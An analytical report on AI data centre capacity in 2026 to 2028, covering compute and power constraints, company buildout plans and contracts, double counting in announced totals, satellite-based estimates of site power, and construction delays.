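Holbrook and colleagues make the stronger claim that a gigawatt of inference can earn $100 billion a year at margins above 90%, which would pay for a $5 billion power plant in 20 days. This is probably close to a best case, since laboratories use much of their computing for research that brings in no immediate revenue. But even a tenth of that revenue would pay for the plant in under seven months.

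Being willing to pay for power doesn't guarantee that suppliers can deliver it. If every new AI data centre in 2027 ran on its own turbines, the industry would need 59 to 85 GW of turbines, including spares, which is at least as much as the leading manufacturers can make for the whole world in a year. The IEA also doubts that on-site power will be faster than the grid for most large projects. Higher prices can bring more engines to market within a year or two, but Oracle's experience in New Mexico suggests that they do little to speed up court cases or pipeline reviews.

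Events in 2026 mostly supported Epoch AI's view. AI capacity kept growing fast, and TSMC's customers said chips were their bottleneck. High prices also attracted new suppliers, as Epoch AI had predicted. The number of companies making on-site generators nearly doubled, and orders reached 20 GW in a single quarter. But construction lagged far behind orders, with only about 3 GW of American computing due to run on power generated on site by December.

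Chips are therefore likely to remain the tighter limit through most of 2027. In 2028 the United States could be short of power for 18 to 26 GW of AI data centres, using Morgan Stanley's estimate of supply, or for 32 GW, using its estimates of both supply and demand. At the pace that chip factories can support that year, the 18 to 26 GW shortage equals about four months of new capacity worldwide, and the 32 GW shortage equals about six. Companies could recover some of that time by building more data centres abroad.

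## Buildout plans the companies have published

The AI companies' published plans add up to more than 100 GW. Some of that capacity is due after 2029, some appears in several companies' totals, and some may never be built.

A plan can be announced, under contract, financed or under construction, and most are still at an early stage. According to FXStreet's *148 gigawatts announced, 12 running*, an opinion piece based on data from the research firm Sightline Climate, developers announced 148 GW of very large data centres between the start of 2024 and mid-2026. Of that, 20.6 GW was under construction and 12.3 GW was operating.

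| Company | Plan | Date promised | Chips | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Low double-digit" GW in total | 2027 | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Amazon | Internal forecast |
| OpenAI | 10 GW in the United States | Originally 2029 | Same mix | Contracted by April 2026 |
| OpenAI | 30 GW in total | 2030 | Same mix | Goal in a company memo |
| Anthropic | Up to 5 GW from Amazon | Nearly 1 GW by end of 2026 | Trainium2 to Trainium4 | Contracted, with minimum payments |
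| Anthropic | About 3.5 GW through Google and Broadcom | From 2027 | Google TPU | Contracted, with a condition |
| Anthropic | Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 | December 2026 | Nvidia | Contracted, cancellable from early 2027 |
| SpaceX (xAI) | At least 13 GW in total | End of 2027 | Nvidia | Announced; 3.6 GW under construction |
| Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone | More than 20 GW for AI laboratories | Through 2028 | Google TPU at first | Just over 1 GW financed |
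| Amazon | Double its cloud power capacity | 2027 | Trainium, Nvidia | Announced |
| Microsoft | Double its data centre footprint | Late 2027 | Mostly Nvidia | Announced |
| Google | About 110,000 GPUs rented from SpaceX | October 2026 to June 2029 | Nvidia | Contracted |
| Meta | Up to 5 GW at Hyperion, Louisiana | "Several years" | Mostly Nvidia | First phase under construction |
| OpenAI and partners, Abu Dhabi | 1 GW of a 5 GW campus | First 200 MW in 2026 | Nvidia | First phase under construction |

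### OpenAI

OpenAI's forecast of "low double-digit" gigawatts is imprecise, and Epoch AI uses 12 GW at the end of 2027 as an illustration. Outside forecasters expected the company to have 5 to 6 GW by the end of 2026. To reach 12 GW, it would then have to add about 6.5 GW in 2027, more than three times the 1.9 GW it had at the end of 2025.

In April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of 10 GW of computing capacity in the United States years early. Vedomosti's *OpenAI опередила график по наращиванию вычислительных мощностей для ИИ* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that OpenAI had signed contracts for this capacity. Most of it did not yet exist. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that the company had added 3 GW of this in the previous 90 days, including 2 GW from Amazon.

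Stargate began in January 2025 as a $500 billion project of OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank. OpenAI now uses the name for all its data centres, so its own total already includes the capacity announced for Stargate.

OpenAI's 30 GW goal comes from a memo that Bloomberg obtained and Tangermann describes in *OpenAI’s Latest Thing It’s Bragging About Is Actually Kind of Sad*. OpenAI wrote the memo partly to show that it was ahead of Anthropic, which it expected to have only 7 to 8 GW by the end of 2027. In August, OpenAI leased a 10 GW campus from SoftBank's energy company, Deutscher (2026) reports in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. The campus is probably part of OpenAI's plan to reach 30 GW.

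### OpenAI's compute budgets

OpenAI has changed its spending plans at least twice. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke of commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. By April 2026 the company planned to spend $600 billion through 2030, less than half the original figure, as Tangermann notes. In September the projection rose to $856 billion (Shilov 2026, *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*).

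OpenAI's April cut was smaller per year than in total, because the new budget also covered fewer years. Altman's figure averages $175 billion a year. If the later budgets cover 2026 to 2030, April's averages $120 billion a year and September's $171 billion, so by September OpenAI's planned annual spending had almost returned to its original level.

The budgets can also be compared with the plan for 30 GW. Suppose that OpenAI has 5.5 GW at the end of 2026 and 12 GW a year later, then adds 6 GW a year until it reaches 30 GW at the end of 2030. Using the average capacity in each year, it would need:

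3.7 + 8.75 + 15 + 21 + 27 ≈ 75 gigawatt-years

In 2025 OpenAI spent $16 billion on an average of 1.25 GW, or about $13 billion per gigawatt-year. The $600 billion budget allows $8 billion per gigawatt-year, which would have required prices to fall by almost 40%. The $856 billion budget allows about $11 billion. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which implies a price per gigawatt-year close to that of 2025. The larger budget therefore fits the 30 GW goal much better, and the increase does not necessarily mean that OpenAI wants more capacity than it did in April.

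### Anthropic

Anthropic had about 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, by OpenAI's estimate, and has spread its orders across more suppliers than any other lab has. In April 2026 it committed to spend more than $100 billion over ten years on Amazon's cloud for up to 5 GW of capacity. The agreement covers Trainium2 through Trainium4, with an option on later chips. In the same month, Anthropic (2026) announced its TPU agreement with Google and Broadcom. Broadcom said in a regulatory filing that Anthropic's use of the agreement's 3.5 GW depends on the company's "continued commercial success", according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*.

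Anthropic also rents capacity from xAI, a direct competitor. In May it agreed to take all of Colossus 1, which has about 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and uses more than 300 MW, plus part of Colossus 2. The original terms, which Willison (2026) quotes from SpaceX's prospectus, were $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side could leave on 90 days' notice. Later agreements raised the payment to about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026.

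These contracts differ greatly in how firmly they bind Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists the terms that Anthropic disclosed before its planned stock market listing:

| Supplier | Amount | Term | Can Anthropic leave early? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161 billion in rent | Five-year leases | Only after a default |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
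| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google breaks the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon breaks the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only for a breach or undelivered capacity |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Partly, if Lambda can't secure the building |
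| AMD | Over $20 billion expected | First chips in 2027 | Only for a breach; no fixed dollar commitment |

Anthropic doesn't give these amounts in gigawatts. According to ServerNews' *За 11 месяцев Anthropic заключила соглашения на сумму $517 млрд* (2026), The Information counted 14.8 GW in deals worth $517 billion that Anthropic signed between October 2025 and September 2026, plus 1 to 2 GW it had reserved earlier. Those deals average about $35 billion per gigawatt. Tom's Hardware puts the total for all the contracts, including TPU capacity reserved for 2028 to 2031, at $782 billion to $807 billion, which would buy 22 to 23 GW at the same price.

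22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, gives a much higher figure than both ServerNews and this estimate. It adds up the announced deals and expects Anthropic to grow from 2 GW at the start of 2026 to more than 30 GW by the end of the decade, though it warns that the timing could be imprecise. The dollar conversion is also rough, because Broadcom leases out only hardware while a cloud contract includes the building and electricity. The 30 GW figure is best treated as an upper estimate.

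Anthropic has also started buying its own power equipment. According to CNA's *Anthropic secures $3.4 billion generator deal for AI data centers, FT reports*, it bought commitments for 1.7 GW of gas generators, though Reuters could not verify this. With the usual allowance for spare units, the generators could supply 1.0 to 1.3 GW of data centres.

### SpaceX, the cloud companies and plans abroad

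SpaceX has the most ambitious target for 2027. It reported 1.7 GW of "nameplate compute capacity" on 30 September and expected 2.5 to 3 GW by the end of the year, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, said he would be surprised if the company had less than 13 GW online by the end of 2027. He was also aiming to add 20 GW of power that year, which he called difficult but possible.

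The power figure SpaceX reported is probably facility power, which includes cooling and losses. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 and the published figure for Colossus 1 add up to about 1.25 GW of IT power. Adding 40% for cooling and losses gives 1.75 GW, almost exactly what SpaceX reported.

SemiAnalysis considers 13 GW achievable for SpaceX and has identified sites for more than 9 GW, including 3.6 GW under construction, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Could Match Google’s 27-Year Data Center Buildout In 18 Months*. Up to 4 GW therefore has no known site, and SpaceX has only about a year to build it. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* reports that SpaceX starts building well before it has decided how to power a site. The 10 GW it wants to add in 2027 would take a fifth of the world's likely output of AI hardware that year.

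The large cloud companies reveal less about their total capacity. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October 2025 that the company's cloud business would double its power capacity by 2027. In the same week, Microsoft's Satya Nadella promised to roughly double his company's data centre footprint within two years. Neither separated AI from ordinary computing. Meta has given a figure for one site, Hyperion. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in July 2025 that the site could grow to 5 GW over several years. Meta also rents capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

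Google supplies TPUs to Anthropic but also pays SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 GPUs. Google therefore has too little AI computing power in the near term, even though it has more than any other company.

The largest plan in the Gulf is a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. In China, Alibaba promised in February 2025 to spend 380 billion yuan, about $52 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. At $38 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 1.4 GW, although costs in China differ and the money also covers ordinary cloud computing. Chinese plans of this size add little to the world total for 2027.

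### The Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone platform

Broadcom and two investment firms, Apollo and Blackstone, want to finance more than 20 GW of hardware for Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories through 2028. In the first deal, described in Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), a separate company borrows money from investors, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. It draws the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive, with some $24 billion due by summer 2027.

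This deal raised $34.5 billion for just over 1 GW, about a twentieth of the planned total. At the same price per gigawatt, the other 19 GW would need another $655 billion. Developers have separately borrowed $15.2 billion for buildings to house Anthropic's hardware, with 1.43 GW of IT capacity across five sites. Most of the platform's 20 GW is therefore unfunded, and the funded part is already included in Anthropic's plans.

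### How totals become inflated

The most common error is counting the same gigawatt several times. Anthropic and Amazon both announced the same 5 GW. Anthropic, Google and Broadcom can each claim the same 3.5 GW, because Anthropic uses the TPUs, Google designs them and Broadcom supplies them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* (2026) describes a campus where Oracle will own the chips and OpenAI will use them, so the campus's projected 5.1 million H100-equivalents count toward both companies' totals.

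Chip deals and data centre deals overlap in the same way. In autumn 2025 OpenAI announced plans for at least 10 GW of systems from Nvidia, 10 GW from Broadcom and 6 GW from AMD. OpenAI arranges the data centres for these 26 GW of chips in separate deals. For example, it will rent 457 MW of AMD chips from the cloud company TensorWave, starting in the first half of 2027 and reaching full capacity by early 2028. ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct* reports that this capacity is part of the existing AMD partnership.

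Rentals between laboratories are harder to subtract because the parties usually disclose the price but not the capacity in gigawatts. Anthropic's payments to SpaceX will reach about $37 billion a year. At the price OpenAI paid in 2025, that would rent 2.9 GW, nearly all the capacity SpaceX expected to have in December 2026. SpaceX also rents GPUs to Google and trains its own models, so Anthropic must be paying considerably more per gigawatt than OpenAI did. Even so, much of SpaceX's current capacity is probably also counted in Anthropic's total.

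Totals can also count options and hopes as if they were orders. "Up to 5 GW" is a maximum, and the full amount is not guaranteed. Musk said in November that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 GW from SpaceX, but he gave no schedule, and Anthropic has announced no such agreement.

Other commitments are firm but extend past 2029. Anthropic's contract with Amazon runs until 2036, and Anthropic expects to receive some of its reserved TPUs as late as 2031. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that some of the company's infrastructure spending will come between 2031 and 2045. A large contract signed in 2026 may therefore add little capacity by 2029.

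### Plans that changed during 2026

Most of the large changes in 2026 were increases. SpaceX raised its target from 10 to 13 GW within two months, and Anthropic's monthly payments to SpaceX are due to reach two and a half times the level agreed in May. Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, excluding equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $266 billion in June. It had signed another $245 billion, including leases, by the time of its listing documents.

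OpenAI made cuts too. By April it had decided against expanding its Stargate site in Texas, paused a British project because of high energy costs and dropped a site in Norway. Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reports that in November, after candidates who favour restrictions on data centres won American elections, the company was discussing whether to revise its capacity expectations for 2027. Radar Digital is a small outlet, and its report is weak evidence of an actual cut.

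When a deal falls through, another customer may take the same capacity, so adding up announcements can count it twice. In August, TensorWave agreed to lease up to 650 MW at Project Matador, a campus near Amarillo, Texas, but the parties missed the deadline for completing the deal. The developer, Fermi, then reached a preliminary agreement with an unnamed cloud company for 600 MW there. The two announcements add up to 1,250 MW but cover roughly the same 600 MW of data centre.

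Projects that go ahead are often delayed. Of 110 large data centres due to open in 2025, 26% were late and another 10% quietly changed their opening dates, according to FXStreet. It also reports that $150 billion to $200 billion of spending planned for 2026 is likely to slip into 2027 and 2028. At $38 billion per gigawatt, the delayed spending would pay for 4 to 5 GW.

### Counting each gigawatt once

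OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have given enough information to calculate a rough total without double counting. The calculation starts with eight headline figures: 30 GW each for OpenAI and Anthropic, 13 GW for SpaceX, the 10 GW that Anthropic might want from SpaceX, SB Energy's 10 GW campus, Amazon's 7 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic, the 20 GW financing platform, and Broadcom's 3.5 GW for Anthropic.

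| Step | GW remaining |
|---|---|
| Add all eight figures | 124 |
| Remove suppliers' figures for the laboratories' capacity | 83 |
| Remove the 10 GW that Anthropic has not ordered | 73 |
| Remove OpenAI and Anthropic capacity due after 2027 | 33 to 39 |
| Remove capacity due by the end of 2026 | 19 to 25 |

For the end of 2026, the table uses the middle of each forecast, which is 5.5 GW each for OpenAI and Anthropic and 2.75 GW for SpaceX. For the end of 2027, it assumes 12 GW for OpenAI and gives two cases for Anthropic. The low case uses the 7.5 GW in OpenAI's memo. The high case is about 14 GW and assumes Anthropic grows by the same amount each year to reach 30 GW at the end of 2029.

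Capacity that Anthropic already rents from SpaceX is counted twice in both year-end totals, so it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. New rentals would not cancel out, because only the later total would include them. In August SemiAnalysis assumed that SpaceX would rent out half its additional capacity. If Anthropic took all of that half, the planned additions for 2027 would drop to between 17 and 20 GW. The full range is therefore 17 to 25 GW, or about 18 to 31 GW of facility power if OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures leave out cooling.

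Other buyers also need chips. The three companies were on course to add about 12 GW of facility power in 2026, out of roughly 28 GW worldwide, which left 16 GW for other buyers. If those buyers add the same amount in 2027, the worldwide total for that year comes to 34 GW at the low end. If their additions grow by 70%, the recent growth rate of spending by large cloud companies, the total comes to 58 GW at the high end.

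The same method gives rough figures for 2028. OpenAI would add 6 GW and Anthropic 8 to 11 GW. SpaceX has no comparable target. Other buyers would add between 16 GW if there is no growth and 46 GW if there is a second year of 70% growth.

| New capacity, GW | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, counted once | 18 to 31 | 17 to 24, without SpaceX |
| The same plus all other buyers | 34 to 58 | 33 to 70 |
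| Large projects scheduled, from Sightline | 31 | 26 |
| SemiAnalysis forecast of data centres built | 50 | |
| AI hardware that factories can supply | 45 to 50 | 60 to 70 |
| Needed to stay on the trend line | 45 | 80 |

### Do the plans exceed supply?

The middle of the range of the companies' plans for 2027 is 46 GW, and factories can probably make enough chips for 45 to 50 GW. If every company aimed for the top of its range, the industry would be 8 to 13 GW short of chips.

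There may be enough buildings. Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026) forecast 50 GW of new data centres in 2027 in *Datacenters 2027*, somewhat more than the 43 GW attributed to their firm, SemiAnalysis, a few weeks earlier. They count more than 24 GW at just 40 campuses that are in advanced construction and due that year. The investor Brad Gerstner had guessed that the industry would build only about 25 GW in total. He would be right only if many of these campuses were late or the hundreds of other sites under construction added almost nothing. SemiAnalysis sells the data behind its forecast, but Ontiveros and colleagues acknowledge labour shortages and late equipment and say that their model allows for both.

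Sightline's schedule is more pessimistic. If 36% of the 31 GW due in 2027 slipped, as 36% of projects did in 2025, only about 20 GW would open on time. But Sightline tracks only projects above 50 MW announced since 2024, and satellite images suggest it misses some construction. It also counts only 12.3 GW of operating capacity, far below the 35 to 45 GW of AI data centres estimated to be in service in September 2026. Its data are therefore better evidence of how often projects slip than of how much capacity will be built worldwide.

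The plans for 2028 stay within the chip forecast except at the very top of the range. They are also less complete, because companies still have time to start more data centres.

American power supply is a more serious problem for 2028. By the end of that year, OpenAI would have 18 GW, Anthropic 19 to 22 GW and SpaceX at least 13 GW. Including cooling, and after subtracting some capacity that SpaceX rents to Anthropic, the three would need roughly 55 to 70 GW. Morgan Stanley's estimates imply that all American data centre developers together will have about 62 GW. If Anthropic had only the roughly 16 GW it had contracted by September, the three would still need 54 to 61 GW before subtracting rentals.

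Some of this capacity will be abroad, but OpenAI's 10 GW of contracts are for American sites, and Anthropic says the vast majority of its new Google and Broadcom capacity will be in the United States. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta also need American power for their own services. Unless utilities and generator makers deliver much more than Morgan Stanley expects, several of these companies will have to delay part of their 2028 plans or move it abroad.

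## What satellite images and permits show about construction

Outside observers can use satellite images and permits to check companies' plans against actual construction. A large AI data centre needs cooling equipment that is usually visible from above, and local governments publish many of its permits. Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis and the IEA track sites this way. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI publishes its method and SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies.

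### How to estimate a site's power from outside

A modern AI data centre differs from a warehouse in having cooling units with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Researchers looking for one site often find others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how a search for Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio also turned up new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

Because the electricity ends up as heat, the size of a site's cooling system shows roughly how much power it can use. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it covers. The estimate is then:

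IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Satellite images of one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, show seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit lists the water flow through the towers as 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

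If the number of chips is known, a second method is more reliable:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The factor of 1.14 covers IT equipment outside the AI servers. For Nvidia's NVL72 racks, the servers and this other equipment together need 1.74 times the rated power of the chips. A site with 100,000 chips rated at 1,000 watts each would therefore need 174 MW of IT power.

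Permits for backup generators give a third estimate, because developers often buy enough generators to run the whole site. This method is becoming less reliable, since many of the largest AI data centres now install less backup. Permits also describe plans, which can change.

Epoch AI had six estimates of the power each building at OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, would need. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW including cooling, and it settled on 147 MW. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size.

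In theory, an estimate of a site's power based on its cooling could be wrong by a factor of two. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that figure. The model's usual margin of error is a factor of 1.4 for 80% of estimates, so a site estimated at 1,000 MW probably has between 710 and 1,400 MW.

Opening dates are also estimates. Epoch AI assumes that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if the cooling and power equipment is not yet in place. Images can't show how many chips are inside, and they usually don't show which company is using them.

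Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites and about 44% of the world's AI computing power in September 2026. By 3 December the estimated share was 46%, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. The database misses many sites below 100 MW. Amazon's standard buildings are also hard to assess. They have no obvious external cooling, but each can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

### The largest sites in November 2026

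Epoch AI ranks Stargate Abilene third by IT power, behind New Carlisle and Colossus 2. Applying the usual allowances for cooling and losses changes the order:

| Site | IT power | Facility power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 1.24 GW | 0.7 to 0.8 million |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 MW | 1.32 GW | 1.1 million |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1.15 GW | 1.0 million |

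Colossus 2 has the most computing power because its chips are more efficient. It also has the most facility power, given an allowance of 40%, compared with 20% for Amazon. All these differences are well within the margin of error.

The computing figures for Colossus 2 and Abilene come from a schedule that Epoch AI published in June. In that schedule, Abilene doubles to 1.0 million H100-equivalents on 1 November, five days before the November ranking. The ranking may therefore be based partly on the schedule rather than on a new satellite image.

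The IEA, which counts sites independently, was tracking 93 data centres built specifically for AI by September 2026. Their combined capacity had grown from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years and should reach about 50 GW when all are complete, Tom's Hardware reports. According to Asianet Newsable, the agency calls this measure "inferred potential capacity", which suggests that the sites may not yet use that much power.

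If 35 to 45 GW of AI data centres were running in September, the IEA's sites accounted for 38% to 49% of that capacity, similar to the share that Epoch AI covers. The 33 GW still to come at these sites is less than the 45 to 50 GW of hardware that factories can probably supply in 2027 alone. Much of that hardware will therefore have to go to smaller sites, older buildings or campuses missing from the list.

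### The largest sites due in 2027 and 2028

| Site | Planned IT power | Completion |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Fairwater, Wisconsin | 2,263 MW | Second quarter of 2028 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,925 MW | 2028 |
| Stargate New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 2028 |
| Meta Hyperion, Louisiana | 1,632 MW | 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 1,531 MW | 2027 |

These projections from Epoch AI include only sites where construction has started and completion is reasonably likely. They are much smaller than some of the companies' own targets. Meta's 5 GW target for Hyperion, for example, is about three times Epoch AI's estimate.

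Stargate New Mexico, also known as Project Jupiter, is the most doubtful entry. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.75 GW is exactly the 2.45 GW capacity of the planned fuel cells divided by 1.4, so it appears not to allow for spare units. Holbrook and colleagues allow for them and get 1.3 GW.

The completion date is also in dispute. In June, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, moved their forecast for the site's first power to 2029. New Mexico's land office had refused to let the gas pipeline cross state land, and federal regulators had opened a full review. Holbrook and colleagues, also of SemiAnalysis, expect the first gas in 2027. Oracle had told investors it would deliver capacity to its customer in the first half of 2027.

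Two other campuses are among the largest when sites are ranked by computing power. In Epoch AI's June schedule, Google's Goodnight site in Texas reaches 2.0 million H100-equivalents in October 2027, and the QTS campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, reaches 3.5 million that November. Cedar Rapids had no operating capacity in May 2026 but was scheduled to reach its first million in November 2026, so it is an early test of whether such dates are realistic.

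Most of OpenAI's Stargate programme was still at an early stage in the first half of 2026. Abilene was the only Stargate site in the June schedule with chips running. The six other American sites had none when Epoch AI last checked them, between February and April, and only one had a date for its first phase, January 2027. OpenAI also uses Microsoft's data centres, so progress at these sites is a better guide to its 10 GW of American contracts than to its current supply.

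### Huawei's site at Horinger

Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the few large Chinese AI sites that outsiders have measured in detail. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. It runs Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips.

Horinger has less than a fifth as much IT power as Colossus 2 and gets about 40% as much computation from each megawatt. Together, these differences account for the 14-fold gap in computing power. China could close the gap in IT power by building larger sites, but it would need better chips to get more computation from each megawatt.

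Epoch AI used an image from 18 August 2026 to check which buildings were running. Coloured streaks over some cooling fans showed that the fans were spinning, which indicated that one building was operating. A second was under construction, and work on a third had not begun.

Epoch AI projects that the campus will reach 351 MW and 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028. IT power would double but computing power would grow by only about three-quarters, so Epoch AI isn't assuming more efficient chips. An unconfirmed plan would eventually expand the campus to as many as 50 buildings.

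China has a larger site than Horinger. Alibaba's Zhangbei data centre already had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, though only about an eighth as many as Colossus 2.

### How late the first gigawatt sites were

In November 2025 Epoch AI forecast when five American sites would pass 1 GW of facility power, which includes cooling and losses. Its 2026 ranking uses IT power, which excludes them. New Carlisle is the only one of the five above 1 GW in that ranking, but others may have passed 1 GW of facility power. A site needs 833 MW of IT power to reach that level if cooling and losses add 20%, or 714 MW if they add 40%.

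| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Estimated outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | Late March 2026 | About 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | About July 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Microsoft Fayetteville (Fairwater Atlanta) | March 2026, borderline | Under 0.99 GW in November | At least 7 months |
| Meta Prometheus | May 2026 | Under 0.99 GW in November | At least 5 months |
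| Stargate Abilene | July 2026 | By early November 2026 | 3 to 4 months |

The dates come from step increases in computing power. New Carlisle had 470,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025, or 0.7 to 0.9 GW of facility power, and 690,000 on 23 March, or 1.05 to 1.3 GW. Colossus 2 had about half its current computing power in April, and the June schedule showed it reaching the current level on 1 July. Neither Fairwater Atlanta nor Prometheus is among the three largest sites in November, so each must have less IT power than Abilene's 824 MW. At Epoch AI's usual ratio of facility power to IT power for hyperscalers, that is less than 0.99 GW of facility power.

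The median delay is between four and five months, which is long for forecasts made only two to eight months ahead. Some of that delay may come from better measurements rather than slower construction. The Microsoft and Meta sites are also so close to the threshold that a small error could put them above it.

Epoch AI originally expected the first phase of Fairwater Wisconsin in March 2026, and it was running by mid-April. But the site's expected completion date has moved from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028, a delay of seven to nine months. The expected date for Hyperion's first phase, January 2028, did not change between November 2025 and June 2026.

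### Delay and a cancelled expansion at Abilene

Abilene was the first Stargate site and was meant to be the project's flagship. Crusoe builds and operates the campus, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. The original plan was for 1.2 GW. The campus had 130,000 H100-equivalents in late September 2025, 250,000 by December, and 510,000 in May 2026.

The magazine *Palladium* reports that the campus should have been finished in March 2026 but might not have full power until mid-2027, about 15 months late. Epoch AI's November figure converts to 1.15 GW of facility power, almost all of the original plan, and would mean a delay of about eight months. *Palladium*'s article is a commentary on how AI infrastructure is financed, and Epoch AI's figure may rely on a schedule, so the true delay could be anywhere from eight to 15 months.

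OpenAI and Oracle had also planned to add nearly another gigawatt. According to *Palladium*, they had contracts drawn up and financing in place, but negotiations stalled in the first half of 2026 after OpenAI revised its internal forecasts and decided that the expansion no longer fitted its needs. The deal depended so heavily on one customer that it failed when that customer's plans changed. *Palladium* argues that standard contracts with cancellation fees, and a market for reselling a departing tenant's capacity, would have made the project more resilient.

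The buildings may still go up. Epoch AI's June schedule lists a Crusoe expansion at Abilene with Microsoft as both owner and user, which should have 740,000 H100-equivalents in September 2027 and 1.5 million in November. If that is the same project, OpenAI lost the capacity, but global supply was only delayed.

### The claim that only a third of planned capacity was under construction

In 2026 many news reports claimed that only a third of the year's planned data centre capacity was under construction, or that half of it had been delayed or cancelled. These claims go back to a study that Sightline Climate released on 24 February. The firm was tracking 777 data centres totalling 190 GW. Sightline Climate (2026) found that companies planned to open at least 16 GW of this during 2026, in about 140 projects. Only about 5 GW, or 31%, was under construction. The other 11 GW had been announced but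 showed no further progress.

Sightline predicted that 30 to 50% of the capacity due in 2026 would be late, not that half would be cancelled. It was tracking only nine cancelled projects at the time, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). Latitude Media reported that developers had not disclosed a power source for a quarter of the 2026 projects.

Futurism's *Cancel Culture* then reported that, in the United States alone, only a third of the 12 GW of capacity due in 2026 was under construction, and only 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW due in 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues trace the stronger claim, that half had been cancelled, to headlines that followed a Bloomberg article on 1 April.

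In a separate estimate, the consultancy Wood Mackenzie counted 241 GW of planned data centres at the end of 2025, with only a third under active development. One of its analysts told Fortune (2026) that many of the others would never be built. The estimate covers projects due in any year, so it is weak evidence about those due in 2026.

Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that Sightline's data are incomplete and consist mainly of speculative projects by new developers. By their count, the two largest hyperscalers alone had more than 5 GW under construction. They also found that SemiAnalysis's forecast for capacity at the end of 2026 had changed in six months by only about 1% for sites that North American hyperscalers build themselves, and by less than 5% for sites that other companies build to rent out. Data City, a proposed 5 GW campus in Texas, is an example of a speculative project. It was supposed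 to open its first 300 MW in 2026, but satellite images showed no construction.

SemiAnalysis sells a competing dataset, but Epoch AI's public data support its main point. The capacity additions for 2026 in the June schedule total roughly 9 million H100-equivalents. At the efficiency of Nvidia's B200, that is about 8 GW of IT power, or 10 GW with cooling. Even if a third of those additions were late, the total would be well above 5 GW, and the schedule covers less than half of the world's AI computing power.

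Sightline's record of past delays is more useful, but sources differ on what its 26% figure for 2025 measures. Semafor's *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (2026) applies it to projects, while Sightline's own announcement applies it to capacity. The two measures can differ widely because one late gigawatt campus can have more capacity than ten small sites that open on time.

### How long construction takes

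| Stage | Time |
|---|---|
| Buying land to delivering a data centre | Can exceed 4 years |
| Typical construction of a large site | 12 to 18 months |
| Finished roof to first operation | About 150 days |
| Start of construction to 1 GW of facility power | 1 to 3.6 years |

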